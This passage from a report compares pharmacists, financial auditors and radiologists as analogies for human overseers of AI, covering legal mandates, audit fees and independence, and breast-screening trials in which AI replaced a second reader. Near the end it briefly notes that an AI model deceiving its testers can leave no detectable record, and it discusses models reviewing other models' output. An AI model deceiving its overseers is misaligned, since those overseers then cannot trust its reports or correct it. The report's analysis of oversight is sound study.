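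### Did money and independence follow?

The new role brought pharmacists more interesting work, but it hasn't made the pharmacies that employ them financially secure. Lord Scriven, a vice-chair of the parliamentary group on pharmacy, told the Lords that the NHS pays pharmacies less for dispensing than it costs them, even after a £3.1 billion funding deal. He feared that the government would treat cheaper staff as a reason to cut the fee further, and asked for a promise that it wouldn't. Merron offered to write to him. Baroness Bennett cited a survey by two pharmacy bodies in which only 6% of pharmacies were profitable and 63% could close within a year. Those bodies lobby for funding, so the figures may be somewhat pessimistic. The figures also describe pharmacies' finances, and pharmacists' salaries could have changed differently.

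Scriven's worry applies to human overseers. Once a cheaper checker is allowed to do part of the work, whoever pays can ask why the price hasn't fallen, even if the expert still does the harder part.

Pharmacists' independence has not obviously improved either. Bennett said that only a quarter of British pharmacies are independent and that corporations or supermarkets own the rest. A policy paper from the American Public Health Association (APHA) says that safety culture seems to be eroding in a growing number of US pharmacies and that there is little outside pressure to stop it. A licence gives a pharmacist grounds to refuse an unsafe instruction, but the employer still decides how many prescriptions the pharmacist has to handle.

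Automation also does not always free up the time that the clinical role depends on. Beard notes that a hospital could use the savings to employ fewer people. *The future of pharmacy work* (Martini, Sajtos and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that automation can make dispensing slower and barely change the time spent advising patients. In its survey of pharmacists in New Zealand, those who worried more about losing their jobs were less ready to learn new skills. Only 177 people, about 6% of those emailed, gave usable answers, so this finding may not hold for the rest.

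### Do AI overseers have somewhere to go?

When technicians took over checking prescriptions, pharmacists could move to other useful work that was in demand in the health system. They had studied how drugs work and knew much more than checking required. Doctors were in short supply, and patients were already coming to pharmacies. Andreski and colleagues cite an estimate that 91% of Americans live within five miles of a community pharmacy.

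Pharmacists also needed legal protection to keep some of their new work. In Denmark, technicians have a three-year degree and advise customers on prescription medicines themselves, according to *Pharmacy Technicians' Contribution to Counselling at Community Pharmacies in Denmark*. Only pharmacists may provide medication reviews and a service for people starting a new medicine. Without such rules, well-trained technicians could take over more of the work of advising patients.

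For AI overseers, the nearest equivalent to pharmacists' clinical work would be deciding what a system must be tested for, investigating incidents and advising on whether to use the system at all. An auditor at the lender who understands credit law and can question a branch manager is well prepared for this. A colleague who only draws the quarterly sample and runs standard tests on it is in much the same position as a pharmacy technician, and a rater may be even less prepared.

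AI checkers also gain new skills faster than pharmacy technicians do. Technicians have been checking one another's work since at least 1991, and they still can't do a pharmacist's clinical job without years of further study. Pharmacists had decades to establish themselves on the wards before anyone competed with them for that work. An AI checker that can only run standard tests this year may be able to investigate incidents after its next update, so overseers who give up routine checking could find that AI can do their new work almost as soon as they start it.

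## How did financial auditors win their mandate, and is AI cutting their fees?

Legislators made audits compulsory in response to company failures and a stock market crash. This gave financial auditors their mandate, a legal rule that certain work must be done by a certain kind of person. AI has helped at least one client negotiate a lower audit fee, but average fees in Europe were still rising in the latest figures. Auditors still sign the opinion on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture, whereas pharmacists are handing their final check to technicians.

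### From a voluntary service to required work

Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required registered companies to appoint auditors. The auditors didn't have to be accountants, and many were shareholders who wanted to know what the managers had done with their money. Parliament made audits optional again in 1856. It restored the requirement for limited banks in 1879, after the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed, and for all registered companies in 1900. It did not reserve most of the work for members of recognised accountancy bodies until 1948.

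For nearly half a century, British law required audits but didn't require accountants to do them. Similarly, a law that requires someone to check an AI system doesn't necessarily give the job to professional AI overseers.

In the United States, most companies on the New York Stock Exchange were already buying audits in the 1920s, because lenders and investors wanted them. After the crash of 1929, Congress considered making audits compulsory, and some senators wondered whether government auditors should do the work. Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of certified accountants, argued for leaving the work to private firms, and told a senator who asked who audited the auditors that their own conscience did.

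The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it demand audited accounts from listed companies every year, so accountants gained a regular income from audits that the law had previously required only when securities were sold. Accountants had followed the pattern Nnona describes, in which an occupation does the work before the law recognizes it.

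### Enron and the end of self-supervision

For most of the next seventy years, American accountants largely supervised themselves, partly by having firms review one another's work. That ended after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Raji and colleagues report a widely held view that these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing them, contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

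Andersen employees had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies soon afterwards. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then hardly anything remained of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people.

Andersen's clients still needed audits, so they hired other firms. The mandate had protected the occupation without protecting the firm.

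When Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, it left audits with private auditors rather than giving them to a public agency. The Act gave auditors more work, since larger listed companies now also need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, but banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also ended much of the profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the proposed regulator of AI auditors, to set standards, inspect audit firms and discipline them.

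### The board today

The PCAOB still exists, with less money and mostly new leadership. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have defunded it and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian's office ruled that the provision couldn't stay in the bill, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*.

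The SEC, which approves the board's budget and rules, then removed four of the five board members and appointed Demetrios "Jim" Logothetis as chair, according to *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, by the law firm Parker Poe. The board's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, according to *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025). The board has approved $350 million for 2027, but the SEC has not yet done so, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

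Public companies and brokers fund the board through a levy, but this does not fully protect it from politics because the SEC approves the total. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that the levy fell by 18.4% for 2026.

Enforcement also slowed. Cornerstone Research counts 28 disciplinary actions over audits in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. In June 2026, the board proposed dropping a requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the SEC approved an amended quality control standard on November 2, which takes effect on December 15.

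Washington is still interested in auditors despite the cuts. The SEC is setting up its own team to pursue "bad actors" in auditing, according to Accounting Today's *SEC targets auditing 'bad actors' with new enforcement team*. Parker Poe (2026) expects that another new SEC unit, for financial reporting and accounting cases, may create tension with the PCAOB. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board has reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, one called "super intelligence".

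Supervision probably improves audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not, who were mostly abroad. But listed companies must buy audits no matter how many inspectors the PCAOB employs, so auditors' income depends only loosely on whether anyone checks the quality of their work.

### Does survival show that audits work?

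Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing provides the public mostly with comfort and can thrive without detecting very much. A clean opinion looks the same whether the accounts were sound or the auditor missed a problem, so outsiders can rarely judge an audit by its result. Auditors instead show that they followed an accepted procedure, and organisations learn to keep records that suit the procedure.

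A failed audit can increase the demand for audits, because investigators tend to respond to a scandal by blaming the particular auditor and recommending more or stricter auditing. When Enron collapsed four years after the book appeared, Congress responded by adding to auditors' work.

Auditors usually reply that their critics expect too much. An audit gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no large errors, and preventing fraud is mainly the job of a company's managers and directors. An English judge took a similar view in 1896, calling an auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what they promise and what the public expects.

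It's a fair description of the job, but it supports part of Power's argument, because if the public takes more comfort from an audit than auditors are willing to promise, some of that comfort is unfounded.

Auditors can also point out that much of their effect is invisible. Managers who expect an audit may keep better records, and they can correct the errors an auditor finds before anyone outside sees the accounts. This is plausible, but hard to measure for the reason Power gives. The voluntary audits of the 1920s are better evidence, because lenders lose money when a borrower's accounts are wrong and so had a reason to want audits that found errors.

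A mandate removes that evidence, because a company that must buy an audit will do so even if it thinks the audit is useless. The survival of auditing since 1933 therefore shows that a mandate can last, but not much about how many errors auditors catch.

AI overseers could answer Power's criticism more easily than accountants can. The lender can plant bad loan decisions and publish the share that its auditors catch, whereas nobody can plant a fraud in a listed company's published accounts to see whether the auditor notices. A profession that ran such tests regularly could offer its critics better evidence than its own survival, but it would also have to accept the results.

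### Audit firms and AI in the 2010s

Researchers have studied AI's effect on auditors' jobs for longer than its effect on most overseers' jobs, and they disagree about it. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (*Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, 2022) identified AI specialists at large American audit firms by résumé terms such as "machine learning", then compared firms by how much the share of these specialists had grown over the previous three years. Law and Shen (*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, 2024) identified AI staff in the same way but compared individual offices before and after each hired its first AI employee.

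| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Data | More than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest US audit firms, 2010–2019 | More than 407,000 résumés from 648 offices of 163 firms, 2011–2019 |
| Audit quality | 5.0% lower likelihood that a client later restates its accounts | More accurate opinions on clients' internal controls and on whether clients can stay in business |
| Fees | 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three | No evidence of a fall |
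| Auditor jobs | 3.6% fewer after three years and 7.1% fewer after four | 4.3% more |

The figures from Fedyk and colleagues are for an increase in the share of AI workers of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms differ. Junior staff accounted for the losses, with their numbers falling by 5.7% after three years and 11.8% after four. Fedyk and colleagues found no significant effect on managers or partners. Fees per employee rose, which suggests that firms kept some of the savings.

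The quality result is encouraging but only partly answers Power's objection. A company restates its published accounts only after somebody finds an error, so fewer restatements could mean fewer errors or fewer discoveries. Law and Shen use measures closer to the auditor's own judgment, such as whether clients failed after the auditor doubted their survival. These measures also point to an improvement.

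Law and Shen dispute the finding on jobs. They argue that the earlier study measured the growth rate of auditor jobs, which can slow while the number of jobs still rises. When they repeated the analysis, the result appeared robust only when they controlled for both a firm's size and whether it belonged to the Big Four. Those two variables are highly correlated (0.7), which may make the estimate look more certain than it is.

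Law and Shen's own result may not be causal, since a growing office might hire both AI staff and auditors. They tried to rule this out by using the local supply of AI talent to predict which offices would hire AI staff, and their result held. Both studies could also be right. If offices with AI staff took over work from other offices, they could gain auditors while the firm as a whole lost some.

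Interviews with audit partners didn't settle whether AI is replacing auditors. The 17 partners who spoke to Fedyk and colleagues described changes such as the elimination of lower-level tasks. None of the 11 who spoke to Law and Shen said AI had replaced auditors or would, and several said business growth had increased their headcount. Partners may not be the best sources on this, because they need to promote their firms and recruit graduates.

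Both datasets end in 2019, before audit firms had language models that could read a contract or summarise board minutes. The studies show that an audit firm can use AI for several years without large changes in its fees, but they are a poor basis for estimating how AI agents will affect audit work.

### What has changed since

More recent evidence comes mostly from the firms themselves. CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit* reports that executives from Deloitte, PwC and the consultancy Accenture spoke to the PCAOB's investor advisory group in late April 2026. Will Bible of Deloitte said that AI hadn't changed the firm's workforce much and that people still had to evaluate anomalies and primary evidence, but that this could change. Shawn Panson of PwC called that "today's answer" and said that PwC had reduced its entry-level hiring by a couple of percentage points.

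AI can also create work. Auditors have traditionally tested only a sample of transactions. Melissa Burgum, Accenture's corporate controller, said the company's auditors now run algorithms over every revenue transaction to pick out the unusual ones. This produces slightly more findings, which people have to investigate. Burgum still saw efficiencies overall, because people were testing smaller samples.

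The clearest evidence on fees is a dispute between two audit firms. Grant Thornton UK audits the accounts of KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's partnerships around the world. According to people familiar with the talks, cited in The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, KPMG International told Grant Thornton in 2025 to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if the fee didn't come down significantly. The fee fell from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025, a cut of 14%.

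Besides citing AI, KPMG argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well enough after several years to work faster. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much of the $59,000 each argument accounted for.

Grant Thornton declined to discuss the negotiations but defended its pricing in general terms. It said that high-quality audits rely heavily on expert human judgment, so its fees reflect the cost of its people and the technology that supports them. It accepted that pricing might change as those costs do. This defence is slightly awkward because an auditor who justifies a fee by the cost of the work invites clients to ask for a discount whenever the work gets cheaper. A fee based on responsibility for the audit opinion would be easier to defend, since AI hasn't reduced that responsibility.

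KPMG told the Financial Times that AI can create efficiencies but also costs money to develop and run. KPMG may well give its own clients the same answer when they ask for a discount.

One client's fee doesn't show that audit fees are falling generally. A survey of European audit fees by Ideagen Audit Analytics, published in November 2025, found that average fees had risen over the previous year in every country but one. But KPMG sells audits and knows what they cost to produce. If it thinks, as a buyer, that AI justifies a lower price, other clients will probably try the same argument.

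### Who answers for the opinion?

Regulators have consistently held that human auditors remain responsible when they use AI. In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, issued guidance on AI tools that generate text or carry out tasks with some autonomy. The FRC described the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. "The human auditor is always accountable," according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* (2026) describes a draft statement on the ethical use of AI that British accountancy bodies issued in June.

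The FRC is much more flexible about who does the work. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lets an audit firm have one language model review another's output, or give the same model new instructions and have it review its own output. The second option deserves some caution because Song found that two reviews by one model caught fewer planted errors than reviews by two different models.

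People may also review a tool's output less thoroughly if it does well in testing and staff know how to use it. A firm can accept more mistakes from an AI tool than from the older method, as long as the whole audit becomes less likely to miss a serious error. That could happen if the tool reads every contract where a person would have read thirty. The FRC mentions the danger of human expertise eroding over time, but leaves it outside the guidance, which covers only the quality of audits that use the tools.

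American regulators have said more about their worries over AI than about detailed rules for it. In December 2025 George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, warned that relying too much on AI could "erode qualities that go to the core" of being an effective auditor, as CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) reports. But at an advisory meeting of the PCAOB (2025), a speaker argued that firms unsure what the standards allowed might go back to less effective manual methods.

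Logothetis, Botic's successor, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). The board may struggle to judge which part AI can do. Logothetis told the April meeting that the board had only just started thinking about training its inspectors on AI and that "the firms are ahead of us".

These positions protect the auditor's role as signatory far better than they protect the hours of audit work. A person has to take responsibility for the opinion, but no regulator has fixed how many people must work on the audit or for how long, so the same auditor can sign after far fewer hours of work. Law and Shen cite a study in which drones and counting software cut the time for an inventory count from 681 hours to 19, a reduction of 97%.

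A law requiring a registered overseer to sign the lender's AI audits would secure one of the six auditors' jobs and perhaps raise that person's pay. Protecting the other five would require a rule setting a minimum amount of human checking, like the 5% that pharmacists rechecked daily in Wisconsin's pharmacy pilot. Such a minimum for AI audits would preserve some hours, and it would also catch some errors if people rechecked blind. Employers would probably resist it more than a signature requirement, because its cost would rise with the number of decisions the system made.

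### The client chooses the checker

A mandate creates demand for audits but doesn't make the auditor independent, because the audited company normally chooses its auditor and pays the bill. KPMG threatened to leave its auditor, Grant Thornton, over price, but a client unhappy with an auditor's findings can make the same threat.

Evidence from several kinds of inspection suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the inspector. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the factories they inspected. These auditors were also assigned to factories at random, and others rechecked some of their readings, so the change in payment may not explain all of the improvement. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and they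 are less likely to return to a testing station that failed their car.

The problem gets worse when auditors hope to sell a client other services. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did lower-quality work for clients who seemed willing to buy such services later. This finding supports the Sarbanes-Oxley ban on many of these services, although another study found no similar drop in the quality of independent experts' reports on takeovers.

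Sarbanes-Oxley also put a committee of each listed company's directors in charge of hiring and paying the auditor. This takes the decision away from the managers who prepare the accounts, but the money still comes from the company. The Act requires the lead partner to leave an audit after five years, and the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. One study found few benefits, though restatements rose in the first two years after a change of partner, which suggests that new partners notice errors their predecessors missed. An auditor who stays longer knows the company better but may become friendlier with its managers. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with those they had inspected before.

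AI could make auditors more reluctant to give a client bad news, because they would lose more money if the client left. Suppose an audit brings in $400,000 and needs $300,000 of staff time. If the client leaves, the staff can move to other work and the firm loses $100,000. Then the firm buys AI tools, the staff cost falls to $100,000, and the client negotiates the fee down to $350,000. The tools cost the same whether or not this client stays, so losing the client now costs the firm $250,000.

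The lender's overseers would face the same pressure if they set up as an outside firm, whether or not the law required their signature. Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. Either change would be easier to make before AI audits become a large business. In financial auditing, companies were choosing their own accountants long before 1933, and Congress has never taken that choice away.

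## Why are there still radiologists, and where has AI replaced one?

Radiologists still have jobs largely because doctors keep ordering more scans and because reading images is only part of their work. But AI has replaced a radiologist in one role. Most European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and in 2023 a Stockholm hospital gave one of those readings to software. This automated a form of oversight, since the second reading is there to catch what the first one misses.

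### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. He also said "It might be 10 years", according to The New Republic, but people tend to leave out that hedge.

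The ten years have now passed, and radiologists are scarce and well paid. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs about 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Official projections show American radiology employment growing by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (cited in CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers*). Britain has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, and demand for imaging is growing by 8%, according to a workforce census (cited in Nicholls, *One AI, one radiologist*).

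The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was worse than the prediction. Training a radiologist takes about a decade, so a country that had stopped in 2016 would now be short of them whatever the software could do. The New Republic's writer, a junior doctor, knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

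Hinton has since said that his forecast focused too narrowly on image analysis, and that he was wrong about the speed but right about the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. That defence is fair for mammograms.

### Why the jobs survived

The simplest explanation is that demand for imaging is growing, because populations are ageing and doctors rely more on scans. One Mayo radiologist helped to develop an AI tool that saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. A department with a backlog can use that time to read more scans. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years, or less than 1% a year, so backlogs may last a while.

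Besides reading scans, radiologists advise surgeons, talk to patients and work out what a suspicious patch means given someone's medical history. The labour economist David Autor told The New York Times that predictions of job losses often underestimate how complex people's work is.

Some radiologists, including William Boonn and Woojin Kim, want AI to do the paperwork and leave the images to people. Blackstone, a doctor, objects in *AI Reads First* (2026) that "paperwork never missed a cancer". Boonn and Kim run a company that sells a remedy for overwork, so their interest is commercial as well as professional. But their preference is typical of professionals in Abbott's account, who try to pass on routine work and keep the judgment. The dispute is over whether reading a screening mammogram still counts as judgment rather than routine work.

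Liability and payment rules also favour keeping doctors. American federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret each mammogram, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays a doctor's fee for interpreting a scan. A hospital that stopped using doctors to interpret scans would lose the fee and have nobody to take responsibility for a missed cancer.

The last explanation is that the software isn't reliable enough in every setting. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined 14 studies of AI reading mammograms by itself. On average, the software had an 89% chance of rating a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, but they would expect anything from 73% to 96% in a new setting. The software did no better in newer studies than in older ones.

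The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When researchers then ran it in the background at 12 live sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the score at which the system flags a scan, and somebody has to notice when a reset is needed.

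In most of radiology, these explanations all apply at once, and nobody can say how much each contributes. Breast screening makes them a little easier to separate because the best software there is about as accurate as radiologists. If radiologists still decide whom to call back, a difference in accuracy can't be the only reason.

### One scanner, two hospitals

Even before AI, a new machine could change who was in charge in a radiology department without changing how many people worked there. In *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), the sociologist Stephen Barley followed two Massachusetts hospitals as each began using the same type of CT scanner, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays. Radiologists interpret the scans, and technologists, who rank below them, run the machine.

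At the hospital Barley called Suburban, the technologists had used CT before and most radiologists had not. The technologists ended up explaining images to their superiors, which embarrassed everyone. The radiologists began to stay in their offices, and the technologists took over most routine decisions about scanning.

At Urban, the radiologists knew more about CT than the technologists did. They gave orders, reversed the technologists' choices and sometimes took over the controls. The technologists learned to wait for instructions. They gained some independence later, but the radiologists kept much more control than those at Suburban did.

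Both places had the same machine, and the difference came largely from who understood it when it arrived. If the lender's auditors choose and configure their machine checker themselves, and can explain its mistakes to the board, they will probably end up directing it, as Urban's radiologists did. If only the vendor's engineers understand it, the auditors may keep their titles but stop attending the meetings where people decide how to use it.

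### What the second reader does

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages of Swedish screening. Two radiologists each read the mammogram without knowing the other's opinion. If both find it normal, the woman gets a letter saying so. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Only some of the recalled women need a biopsy, which a pathologist examines for cancer.

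The second reading roughly doubles the reading work, although only about one woman in 200 has a cancer to find. As a safeguard, it is better designed than most oversight of AI, because the second reader sees every case, judges it without knowing the first reader's opinion, and can refer it for discussion without anyone's permission.

### The hospital that replaced one

Dembrower and colleagues ran their trial, ScreenTrustCAD, at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system from the South Korean company Lunit each independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and any case that at least one of them flagged went to discussion. This design let the researchers work out what would have happened with fewer readers.

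| Readers | Sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 73 fewer women. The AI flagged more cases than a second radiologist would have, but the radiologists who discussed them dismissed most. Replacing the second radiologist with AI halved the radiologists' first-stage readings but added about 1,560 discussions for every 100,000 women.

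The last row shows what the second radiologist adds once the AI is in use. Adding that radiologist to the other two readers found 8 more cancers, but required 55,581 more readings and led to 160 more recalls. That is about 7,000 readings for each extra cancer found. A woman with one of those 8 cancers would think the extra readings well worthwhile, but a health service short of radiologists could probably find more cancers by using their time elsewhere.

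"AI alone" is a slightly misleading label, because radiologists still held the discussion and decided on every recall. They could also see that two other radiologists had looked at the images. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that this made the radiologists in the discussion too ready to dismiss a case that only the AI had flagged, which is roughly the reverse of automation bias. A hospital with no human readers wouldn't have those two opinions, so its number of recalls might not match the 861 reported.

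The trial also did not measure how many cancers all three readers missed, because women whom all three cleared had no further tests. This shared error matters most for deciding whether a second reader is independent. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs, and Dembrower was one of the 11 radiologists who did the reading.

The hospital made the change in June 2023. According to Lunit figures reported by Imaging Technology News (2024), cancers found rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000 women and recalls fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, compared with a nine-month period before the pandemic. Reading time fell by more than 36%. Nicholls reports that Dembrower later gave a larger fall in recalls and a slightly smaller rise in detection. Both sets of figures are before-and-after comparisons, and other things will have changed at the hospital in five years.

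The radiologists no longer worked evenings and weekends to clear a backlog, and the five-to-six-week wait for a clinical mammogram disappeared. They now spend more time on women who have cancer, according to Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found with the help of AI* (2023). They gave up a task that nobody would miss while other patients were waiting, as the English radiotherapy staff did when they stopped drawing outlines by hand.

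### Having fewer people read, or nobody

Two other trials used the Transpara system, which scores each mammogram for risk, to decide how much human attention each one should get. MASAI randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported its detection results. The other trial, in Córdoba, Spain, assessed every woman with both methods (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography*).

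| | MASAI | Córdoba |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,915 | 31,301 |
| Scans that AI rated low risk | One radiologist read them | Nobody read them |
| Scans that AI rated higher risk | Two radiologists read them, with AI's marks | Two radiologists read them, with AI's support |
| Cancers found, with AI and without | 338 and 262 | 228 and 198 |
| Recall rate, with AI and without | 2.1% and 1.9% | 5.5% and 4.8% |
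| Human readings, with AI and without | 61,248 and 109,692 | 22,768 and 62,602 |

MASAI's final results came out in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. They include the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Some of these are cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

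ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the press release for the final results, describes this as a 12% reduction. But the difference, 82 cancers against 93, could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it showed this with 44% fewer readings.

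The share of cancers that screening caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but that rise may overstate the benefit. Women were randomly assigned to two groups of about the same size, so both should have had similar numbers of cancers. After two years, doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 are probably cancers that ordinary screening would find at the next appointment, when treatment may be harder. Others might never have harmed anyone. The AI group had 68 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group, and some cancers of this kind never spread.

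MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's marks, which might have made them careless about unmarked areas, as the July 2026 study of misleading AI advice suggests. If so, they missed fewer cancers this way than they found because of the AI.

The Córdoba trial went furthest in testing AI without a radiologist. The system scored each scan from 1 to 10, and the AI strategy treated scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal without anybody looking at them. These made up 19,917 scans, or 63.6% of the total. Every woman also had an ordinary double reading, so nobody in the trial depended on the AI alone.

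According to OncoDaily's summary of the trial, the AI strategy missed 24 cancers that ordinary reading found, but it found 54 that ordinary reading missed. Only 11 of the 24 were in scans that no human would have read. The other 13 were in scans that two radiologists read with the AI's help, so human reading did not guarantee detection either. Nine of the 11 were in three-dimensional mammograms, where the AI strategy also found hardly any extra cancers.

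The AI strategy would have recalled about 220 more women to find 30 more cancers. Recalls rose by 14.8%, so the strategy failed the trial's test, which allowed a rise of 5%. The increase came from the scans that people read, since those that nobody read produced no recalls. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Elías-Cabot and colleagues want more research on the law and safety of leaving scans unread.

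England is testing the more cautious change, in a trial of whether software can replace the second mammogram reader at 30 sites (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The trial began in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, at a cost of £10 million (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, the profession's UK body, welcomed the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Because the profession has a 29% shortfall, it can welcome software that takes some of its work.

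### What a headcount misses

In these trials, jurisdiction, meaning who decides, changed even though radiologists' salaries and staff numbers did not fall. Those figures measure how scarce radiologists are, so judging AI's effect on radiology by counting radiologists would miss this change.

In Stockholm, AI took over half of the initial reading, but radiologists still decided which women to recall. Dembrower calls the radiologist "the lead and the decision maker". Under the Córdoba design, AI would make the final decision on nearly two-thirds of women, and radiologists' only control over those decisions would be their agreement to the cut-off score. They would still confirm every suspicion of cancer, but they would no longer see the scans the AI had cleared, including any in which it had missed a cancer.

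The Stockholm arrangement may not last either, since Nicholls reports that attention there is moving to reading by AI alone. Gommers says that MASAI doesn't support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. Ciurescu and colleagues also think the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not an autonomous one. Dembrower and colleagues point out that if AI read alone, no doctor would ever look at most mammograms, and that it is unclear how new radiologists would learn to read them.

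Screening is also unusual in how well people can measure the checker's accuracy, so radiologists could hand over a reading and still find out if it went badly. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious patch is cancer, and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, reveal many of the misses within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* quotes the head of the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång, saying that enough time had passed to assess the cancers that screening had not detected.

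The lender gets later evidence of only one kind of mistake. A default shows that approving the loan may have been a mistake, much as an interval cancer shows that a screening result may have been wrong. An applicant whom the system wrongly refused never borrows, so no later event reveals the error, which is the kind that an audit for unfairness is meant to find. People who test a model for deception may have even less evidence, because successful deception leaves no record that anyone would recognise as a failure.

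Even when trials provide answers, the results can come too late to be much use. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results almost five years later, about version 1.7 of the software. A hospital can accept that delay if its supplier changes the product slowly and tests each version on old images with known outcomes. But a person overseeing AI for an employer that replaces the underlying model every few months would get results for a system no longer in use.

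## Which checking jobs disappeared, and why?

Three jobs that consisted largely of looking for faults have shrunk, each for a different reason. Flight engineers have almost vanished from airliners because regulators dropped a rule that protected the job. England has closed most of its laboratories for reading cervical smears because a better test made most of that work unnecessary. Social media companies are replacing content moderators with AI because software can now apply the written guidelines that moderators followed.

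Pharmacists, auditors and radiologists all kept their professions, so lessons drawn from them alone suffer from survivor bias. All three are licensed, for example, but a licence doesn't guarantee that a profession will last. Flight engineers have one too, and the US Federal Aviation Administration gave only 22 written tests for it in 2025, out of 293,516 tests of all kinds, according to its *2025 Airman Knowledge Tests*. A list of lost jobs has the opposite bias, so it is more useful to compare the two groups and ask what the survivors had that the others lacked.

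### The third seat in the cockpit

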